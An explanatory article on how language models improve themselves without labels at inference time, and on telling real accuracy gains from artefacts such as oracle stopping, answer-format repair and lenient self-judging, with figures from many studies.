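# Self-improvement at inference time without labels: how to tell a real gain from a drift in the model's own judgements

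## What a model can and cannot learn from its own feedback

Unlabelled self-improvement means changing a language model's answers, weights, instructions or memory while the model is in use, guided by the model's own feedback, without any correct answers. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and samples one, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Much recent research exploits that variation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 onwards, 74% of which were from 2026.

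When a model works through 1,000 chemistry questions with nobody to mark its answers, it can change its current answer by drawing more samples and taking a vote, or by rereading and revising its draft. It can change its weights, the numbers set by training, with small updates between questions. It can rewrite its instructions, meaning the prompt that precedes every question and the procedures around it. It can also write to a stored memory, such as a file of worked examples that it consults later.

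These options differ in how long a mistake lasts. Chen and colleagues point out that a bad revision disappears with the conversation. A test-time weight update lasts for a session, but a faulty procedure in a shared library affects every later run. Models have also been poor at writing such procedures. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that the survey cites, human-written procedures raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while model-written ones gave no measurable gain.

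To decide which changes to keep, the model needs a signal, and without an answer key it has three.

- Agreement: ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up.
- Confidence: read it off the model's own token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 as a whole.
- A self-judge's grade: the same model reads its answer and marks it, say from 1 to 10. When Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models do this, 10 was the most common mark from every one of them.

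The proxy score is whichever of these numbers the loop tries to raise. True accuracy is the share of tasks the model answers correctly, as judged by a source independent of the loop. Either can change without the other. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, warn that confidence signals can reinforce confident mistakes and that self-generated targets can lead to confirmation bias.

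### The vocabulary of a gain

Suppose a model answers the same question eight times and gives 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 12, 9 and 21. The majority answer is 17, with 62.5% agreement. Majority-vote training uses 17 as a pseudo-label, which means it treats 17 as correct and rewards every sample that matches it. If the right answer is 12, the training reinforces a wrong answer.

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample, so it is 0.30 for a question that a model gets right in 30% of samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right, which for nine samples on the same question is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 0.96. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples, and it depends on how often the wrong answers agree. If no wrong answer repeats, maj@9 is about 0.82, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong samples give the same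 answer, maj@9 is 0.10, which is lower than the accuracy of a single sample.

Voting over more samples does not always raise accuracy, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that accuracy rises steadily with more samples. The guide also explains that a model that is right 30% of the time can still get the correct answer by voting if its errors are scattered across different answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) says that voting "backfires" on a question when a vote over 64 samples does worse than one sample. According to figures from that paper quoted by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, for the two models tested.

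Real models sit between the two extremes. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, which is 0 when errors never repeat and 1 when they always do. The experiment used Qwen3 models, whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so voting as a whole did not clearly suffer.

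Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 80% confident in each of 100 answers is calibrated if 80 are right and overconfident by 28 percentage points if 52 are.

A held-out set consists of items that nobody used to choose changes, stopping points or settings. Someone with 200 labelled questions might use 100 of them to pick the best prompt, which scores 74% on those questions, then run it once on the other 100 and report that score, 69%.

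### Two models that agree with themselves

Two imaginary models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. On every question, each model gives one answer in 80% of its samples and the opposite in 20%. Model A's more common answer is right on 90 of the questions, and Model B's is right on 10.

Let both loops do the obvious thing and push each model towards its favourite answer until it gives nothing else.

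| | Agreement before | Agreement after | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% | 74% | 90% |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | 26% | 10% |

The proxy score rises by 20 points for both models, but true accuracy rises by 16 points for Model A and falls by 16 for Model B. It may be impossible to tell the two cases apart from the models' outputs, because the same outputs can be right under one answer key and wrong under another, and the loop has no access to the key.

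There is a theorem close to this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) treats a classifier with labelled training data that then meets unlabelled data of a different kind. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if one's assumptions already pin down how answers depend on inputs there. It follows that no estimation method works for every kind of shift. A loop that trusts agreement is therefore making an assumption, roughly "my frequent answers are usually right", and it takes labels or some other outside evidence to test it. Ten labelled questions would separate Models A and B almost every time. (Real disputes tend to be over a few points, which takes many more.)

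It is common for a model to be systematically wrong on hard questions, though one that is systematically wrong on everything, like Model B, would be strange. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. An agreement threshold of 80% would accept all of these answers, right or wrong.

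The participants wrote their own prompts and did not log model versions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Ding reran part of the comparison with fixed model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did (89% against 82%), although the two models had the same majority accuracy. Some of the agreement seemed to come from the order of the answer options rather than from chemistry or physics. Shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy from 50% to 29%, though with wide error bars.

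Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition Ding tested, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The signal is weak, and its strength varies with the model and the task in ways that cannot be detected from within the loop.

Using the model's confidence does not clearly solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. In one pair of runs with identical model weights, a higher probability on the final answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. Adding more judges is not a sure fix either, because judges can agree and all be wrong, the problem named in the title of *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026).

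### Why a reported score can rise

So a loop runs overnight and its score goes up. There are at least six possible reasons.

1. The answers are better: the model now solves problems that were previously beyond it.
2. The model has sharpened. It gives its favourite answer more often, and that answer was already the favourite.
3. The formatting is repaired. The model used to write "the answer is twelve" where the grading program wanted "12".
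4. Selection was lucky: the loop tried many changes of equal quality and kept whichever one happened to score highest.
5. Test items leaked. If a model with 60% accuracy stores the answers to 10 of 100 test questions, it gains about four points and has learned nothing that transfers.
6. The judge became more lenient, so that the same answer, word for word, earns a 7 in the first round and an 8 in the tenth.

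Models can raise their measured scores by learning to format answers correctly. Song and colleagues had models filter their own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and then trained them on the solutions that remained. After one round, two of the models did better than the filtered solutions they had learned from. The extra gain came from the answer format. Before training, a lenient program that searched the whole text found more correct answers than a strict one that looked only in the required place, but this difference disappeared after training.

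Sharpening is harder to classify, because it can raise true accuracy, as it did for Model A. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it as tilting a model towards the responses that score highest on the model's own measure of certainty. The sharpened model returns approximately the y that maximises r(y | x), where x is the question, y is a response, and r is a reward computed from the original model alone. Sampling 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest probability often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. This is a real gain for a user who wants one answer, but it is limited, because sharpening alone can only produce answers that the original model could already have given.

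He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 of the runs, the model's default answer did not change between right and wrong, and the model only became more confident in the answer it started with. One symptom of this sharpening is that pass@k rises for small k and falls for large k. Song and colleagues observed this over repeated rounds, as common answers became more common and rare correct ones dropped out.

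### Feedback from a compiler, a proof checker or an experiment

If Models A and B are instead given programming tasks, and Model A's programs mostly work when run while Model B's mostly crash, the two records now differ because the results depend on something other than each model's opinion of its own work. A proof checker does the same for formal proofs, and a laboratory measurement does the same for predictions about the world, though more slowly and with noise. In each case, the loop receives new information without a human supplying an answer. He and colleagues add that a compiler's reliability doesn't change as the model improves, whereas a signal from the model's own probabilities shifts with every update.

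Chen and colleagues rank formal checkers highest among the available feedback signals, followed by test suites and other execution results, then model judges, and finally the model's own confidence and its agreement with itself. They find that reported self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked signals, though they describe this pattern as qualitative.

Stronger forms of feedback, such as tests and proof checkers, also have gaps. A sorting program can pass three tests and still fail on an empty list. If the model wrote both the program and the tests, one misreading of the task can make both wrong. A proof checker establishes that a proof fits its formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement captures the original question. Even a sound reward doesn't guarantee a stable training loop. The survey describes a case in which training on code with a checkable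 reward raised pass@1 and then collapsed it, sometimes to near zero.

### When checking is easier than answering

A model's own feedback cannot add information, but it can sometimes help. The usual explanation is that a model can recognise some correct answers that it seldom produces. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes a search, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

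Song and colleagues define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, J is average true performance, û_g is the grade from g, and w is a rule that turns grades into weights, such as "keep everything above 7". In a self-improvement loop, f and g are the same model. Suppose the model produces 100 answers, 40 of them right, and accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 60% right, compared with 40% for all answers, so the gap is 20 points. If the model becomes a more lenient judge and accepts 36 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%, but the accepted answers are only 40% right and the gap falls to zero.

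If a model's accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share e of wrong ones, the accuracy among accepted answers is at / (at + (1 − a)e). This exceeds a exactly when t is greater than e, so even quite a bad judge can help if it accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. A majority vote is also a check in this sense. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a positive gap whenever the selected answer is more accurate on average than a single sample, and majority voting produced one on three of its test sets. For Model B above, the gap is negative.

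How much a model gains from filtering its answers by its own judgement depends heavily on the task. Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added less than a percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing on the sudoku puzzles, which suggests that even when answers are easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the model can do the checking.

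In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could verify a fact before they could recall it. This differs from the trivia result, probably largely because most of the wrong candidates came from outside the model. In a self-improvement loop, the wrong answers are the model's own, so it already finds them plausible. After training on a changed fact, the models also still accepted the old answer even though they produced the new one, so a self-judge of this kind would let outdated answers through.

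The broadest test of self-checking is less encouraging than the sudoku figures. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, measuring how much accuracy a solver would gain if it kept sampling until a checker accepted an answer. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker of a different family. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate round of checking has less to catch in recent models because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

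## A model that revises its own answers

The most direct way for a model to use its own feedback is to answer a question, criticise the answer and write a new one. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version and uses one model with three prompts. The model answers the first prompt. The second prompt contains that answer and an instruction to write specific, usable feedback on it. The third contains both the answer and the feedback, and the model rewrites the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n with a loop, comments that the loop is slow and that a formula exists, and rewrites the program using n(n + 1)/2. The model repeats the feedback and rewriting steps up to four times without being given a correct answer.

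The results looked very good in 2023. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. GPT-4's chat replies went from winning 25% of comparisons to winning 75%.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% on school word problems, and GPT-3.5's score did not change. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Only about 75% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the model could fix some of the errors it had missed, and the gain rose to more than 5 points.

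### How an answer key got into the loop

Other researchers had reported large gains from revision on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several of these gains to the use of the answer key. The revision loops had checked each answer against the key and stopped once the answer was correct, which is called oracle stopping. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with oracle stopping, then removed the key and let the model decide when to stop. The table gives percent accuracy on the GSM8K word problems and the multiple-choice CommonSenseQA questions.

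| | First answer | Revised, with oracle stopping | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Oracle stopping leaves every right answer unchanged, so accuracy cannot fall however bad the revisions are. Even guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the loop allowed two revisions. A guesser who never repeats a rejected option would, on average, fix a quarter of the wrong answers on the first revision and a third of the rest on the second. That is half of the wrong answers in total, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

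Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to look for problems nudges it towards another option, since the wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to sound relevant.

Huang and colleagues found two more weaknesses in the earlier work. First, revision takes several model calls, so a fair test compares it with other uses of the same number of calls. On GSM8K, nine responses from copies of GPT-3.5 debating each other gave 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine responses gave 88.2%. Second, some of the initial prompts were too vague. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised its score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the missing instructions into the first prompt, the score was 81.8%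 without revision and fell to 75.1% after revision.

### When revising only the doubtful answers pays

If revision breaks right answers, an obvious remedy is to revise only when the model's confidence is low. Whether such a gate pays depends on five quantities:

- acc₀, the accuracy of the first answers
- TPR (true positive rate), the share of wrong first answers that the gate flags for revision
- FPR (false positive rate), the share of right first answers that it flags
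- r, the repair rate: the share of flagged wrong answers that revision makes right
- d, the damage rate: the share of flagged right answers that revision makes wrong

Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes right or a right one becomes wrong. A share 1 − acc₀ of the answers start out wrong, the gate flags TPR of those, and revision repairs r of what it gets. The same reasoning gives the losses, and the difference is the net gain:

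gain = (1 − acc₀) × TPR × r − acc₀ × FPR × d

This identity is the starting point of Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, by the same three researchers who wrote the survey of recursive self-improvement. Rearranged, it says that gated revision helps when

TPR / FPR > acc₀ × d / ((1 − acc₀) × r)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with acc₀ = 0.7, r = 0.2 and d = 0.1. Revising every answer repairs 60 of the 300 wrong ones and breaks 70 of the 700 right ones, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. If r and d don't depend on confidence, the right-hand side of the condition is the ratio of broken to repaired answers when the model revises everything, which here is 70/60, or about 1.17. A gate that flags 60% of the right answers therefore has to flag more than 70% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy.

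A gate that flags half of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones repairs 30 answers and breaks about 20, which turns the one-point loss into a one-point gain. The usual measure of a confidence signal is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, this gate needs an AUROC of about 0.66. Oracle stopping provides perfect separation (TPR = 1 and FPR = 0), which would gain six points.

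The requirement gets much harder to meet as the model improves, because there are more right answers to break. At 95% accuracy, with the same r and d, the ratio has to exceed 9.5. The requirement also depends on how destructive a revision is. Chen and colleagues give an example with acc₀ = 0.74, r = 0.28 and d = 0.96, where using a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 gains only about a quarter of a point.

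A gate can work even when confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that was 95% confident in every right answer and 90% confident in every wrong one would be ideal, because a threshold between the two would separate them.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out their own better answers. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared the score of that answer with the score of one picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 tests, across models from Llama-2 to GPT-4-turbo, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick.

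That is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The researchers kept the sampling temperature low so that every candidate was a likely answer, and their illustration has three versions of "Utah" among four candidates. Choosing between candidates can't improve the answer when they all agree. The strongest models, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo, did slightly better than random on nearly every task.

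Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 open models repaired wrong answers and broke right ones when revising. The benchmarks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and broke 159. A smaller BoolQ experiment tested 11 models with five wordings of the review instruction. The neutral wording did the least harm, but all five lowered average accuracy, including wording that pushed the model to switch its answer.

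Zhang also trained a gate, a small classifier that uses features of the first answer, such as its confidence and format, to decide whether to revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised everything, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. A gate can therefore block a large gain as well as prevent a loss. Training the gate also requires labelled examples, so the method is not self-improvement without labels. Zhang could not confirm that every gate's training and test questions were separate.

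Some of the starting scores also look oddly low. Llama-3.1-8B began at 17.4% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-7B at 21.7%, on problems where GPT-3.5 had scored 76% in 2023. Revision then raised Llama's score by 25.5 points, which may be mostly recovery from a low starting score. When Zhang checked another model, Qwen2.5-32B, 664 of 1,319 revisions failed to produce a usable replacement.

### Gains from answers that become readable

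Revision can also raise a score by fixing the format of an answer, as training did for Song and colleagues' models. If the model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, or copies a placeholder from the prompt, the grading program marks the question wrong, however good the working is. A second pass gives the model another chance to state its answer in a form the program can read.

Chen and colleagues measured how much apparent self-correction comes from this. They used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, on mathematics, code, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Their 29 cells are combinations of model, task and prompt, mostly with 200 to 400 questions each. In every cell the model answered and then reviewed its work up to twice. They split the change in accuracy into three parts that add up exactly:

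- The content margin covers questions where both the first and the final answer are readable. It is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.
- The format-recovery margin is the share of questions where the first answer was unreadable and the final one is readable and right.
- The format-loss margin is the share where the first answer was right and the final one is unreadable. It counts as negative.

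Some of the cells, in percentage points (the parts may differ from the total by 0.1 through rounding):

| Model and task | Total change | Content | Format recovery | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU, brief review | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU, full re-derivation | −1.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −5.0 |
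| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 14.5 points, nearly all of them from questions where the program could not read the first answer. In the 12 cells where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points.

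The two rows for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU differ only in the review instruction. The model gained 10.5 points when asked to check its reasoning briefly. It lost one point when asked to re-derive the result step by step, because the longer text more often ran out of room before the answer. The content margin was zero both times, so someone could have used the same model and questions to publish either that self-correction helps or that it hurts.

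In a broader comparison, the researchers ran eight cells with their original prompts, which were prone to truncation, and again with repaired ones. The total changed sign in four of the cells. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter model went from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 1.0, with a content margin of −0.3 in both runs. Chen and colleagues describe the content margin as small across the comparison, but their figures don't quite support that. For the smallest model on ARC, a set of school science questions, subtracting the format effect from the total gives a content margin of +4.4 with the old prompts and −4.7 with the new ones. The old ARC figures are unreliable, though, because the program that read the model's answers sometimes picked up a stray letter from unfinished working.

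#### Forcing an answer out of the same text

A revision that makes an answer readable might also change the answer. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues froze the model's text from before and after revision and made the model state an answer from each version. It could use only a single token, an option letter, for multiple-choice questions, and only digits and a few symbols for word problems. Every answer was then readable, so readability could not explain any remaining change in accuracy.

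If format fully explained the gap between the total gain and the content margin, the total gain would shrink to the content margin. Instead, the gap closed by a median of 71%. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, against a content margin of 0.7. The paper describes 71% as the median of eight cells with many unreadable first answers, but only six cells in its table meet the stated cut-off of 8%. The median of those six is 71%, and they range from 55% to 85%. The two cells where the gap closed completely fall below the cut-off.

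Some of the remaining gap may be real improvement on questions that the content margin leaves out. A model that ran out of tokens halfway through a problem may have used the second pass to finish solving it, and the forced answer would not capture that. This is a gain for the user, but a higher token limit on the first attempt might achieve it with less compute. The forced answer is also a new request to the model, so it could itself have changed some answers.

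#### Small models, larger models and the floor

The content margin depended on model size. In five of the six cells for the two smallest models, revision changed 7% to 20% of readable answers and lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Models with 4 billion or more parameters hardly changed any readable answers on most tasks. Trivia was an exception, with small real gains.

The calibration floor is the lowest AUROC at which a gate could gain at least one point, given a cell's accuracy, repair rate and damage rate. Despite the name, it sets a minimum for ranking and has little to do with calibration. All six cells for the smallest models fell short of it. On ARC, the 0.8-billion-parameter model needed an AUROC of 0.84, but its best confidence signal reached 0.65. The larger models changed so few answers that even a perfect choice between first and revised answers would have added at most 3.6 points.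 Only the 9-billion-parameter model on trivia had both a good enough signal and something to gain. When the researchers fixed the signal in advance and tested the gate on held-out questions, it gained half a point.

They also reran a confidence-based prompt from Li and colleagues, under which the model should keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. In the original work, GPT-3.5 improved from 74.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K with a follow-up question when the two answers differed. In the rerun, Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8% to 81.5%, and the 9-billion-parameter model from 89.5% to 88.2%. Much of this small loss occurs because the answer has to go between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

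Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gave five more cells. Totals rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the content margin was zero in all five. These results are weaker evidence because between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and the share exceeded the paper's 25% limit in four of the five cells. For Hy3 on MMLU, which had the largest gain, the content margin covers only 51% of the questions.

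A more general problem with the content margin is that it selects questions on an outcome, since revising partly determines whether the final answer is readable. Questions on which a model runs out of room are probably harder than average, and they may be the ones where a second look would help. The researchers also introduced their limit on unreadable answers after seeing early results. Finally, the main 29 cells use small models with thinking mode switched off, so they provide little evidence about models that have learned to check their work at length.

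### Models trained to check their work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a reason why older models were so bad at correcting their own answers. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The paper's measure of the model's "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of its accuracy after its own errors to its accuracy after the user's, so it is 0 when the model corrects both equally well. The blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 models without reasoning training, but was small or negative for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned from long worked solutions containing corrections, reached the right answer on word problems 92% of the time when the error was its own and 89% when it was the user's.

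The difference seems to come largely from the training data. Typical examples in older instruction sets contain no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median example contains 30 of them in one set of reasoning data and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after an error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

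Every item in these tests contains a mistake, so the tests measure how often models fix wrong answers but not whether adding "Wait" might break right ones. The mistakes are also mostly planted. Presenting a mistake as the user's doesn't help a model that doesn't know it is wrong. When Tsui did this with errors that models had really made, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Training on honest self-assessment goes further. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They then made the writer grade itself and rewarded the accuracy of the grade. Leaving aside a check on formatting, the reward was

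reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − checker's grade|) × quality of the critique

with proof scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. A worthless proof that the model grades as perfect earns nothing. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with a perfect self-assessment earns 1.

After this training, the model's proofs improved with repeated revision. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased from one to eight, and the proofs that the model graded highest were better than its average. DeepSeek's own checking model marked these proofs, so it may share errors with the model that wrote them. But human mathematicians marked the competition results, and they gave the model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition,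 where the best human score was 90. When the model failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

That is a strong result from a loop with no answer key, but the method involved more than a simple second pass. Mathematicians had scored proofs to train the checker, and the competition runs used 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 assessments of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of refinement.

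#### Holding on to a right answer

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that training for accuracy doesn't teach the same skill. They confronted models with opposing arguments from 17 challengers on 327 questions, and the models gave way too readily, whether or not the challenger was right. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84% of the time when the reverse was true. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25% and 93%.

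Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers improved first answers but left this behaviour roughly unchanged. So did SCoRe, a published method for training self-correction. Training worked when the model answered, argued against its answer, ruled on the argument and answered again, with rewards for correct rulings as well as correct answers. The penalty for giving up a right answer equals the penalty for rejecting a valid objection, so the model cannot gain by always keeping its answer or always giving in. Against 11 strong challengers, the rate of giving up right answers was 25 points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma than in the conventionally trained versions, with no loss of first-answer accuracy. In the gain identity, this training lowers d without simply sacrificing r. The method needs reference answers only during training.

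#### A second pass after the model has already checked

Recent general-purpose models can also benefit from a plain request to revise. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check line by line. Revision raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. It changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems.

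On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's accuracy went from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and it lost 77% of its originally right answers. With accuracy this low on multiple-choice questions, many of the changes may be one guess replacing another. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though language models had rated how verifiable each subtask was. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing revision with a vote that uses the same number of calls, which Stav and colleagues did not do.

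Several reasoning models in Zhang's survey also corrected wrong answers while spoiling few right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, but about half of its first attempts had hit the token limit, so this was hardly a test of finished reasoning.

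Gemini Pro gained less than two points on most of the accuracy benchmarks that Stav and colleagues used. Like Lu and colleagues, they suggest that a second pass may have less to do when the model already checks its work during the first attempt. That checking may also help less than its length suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in eight reasoning models' working with their final answers, and concluded that the first candidate matters most. The models also reflected more on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones.

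## Test-time reinforcement learning by majority vote

Revising an answer leaves the model itself unchanged, so the same mistake can return on the next question. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) changes the model's weights instead. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, took the questions of a benchmark without their answers and trained a model on them, using the model's own majority votes as the answer key. Each training step works like this:

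1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program reads the final answer from each response and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm takes 32 of the 64 responses and adjusts the weights so that rewarded responses become more likely and the others less likely.

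The loop later returns to the same question and takes a new vote with the updated model, so the pseudo-label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500 (500 problems), 30 through AMC (83 competition problems), and 80 through AIME 2024 (30 harder problems).

GRPO, the algorithm in the last step, scores each response relative to the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 24 of the 32 responses match the pseudo-label, each of them scores +0.58 and each of the other eight scores −1.73, whether or not the pseudo-label is correct. If all 32 match, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

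### The gains and where they were missing

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's questions, then tested it on those same questions. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training, averaged over 16 responses per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
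| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

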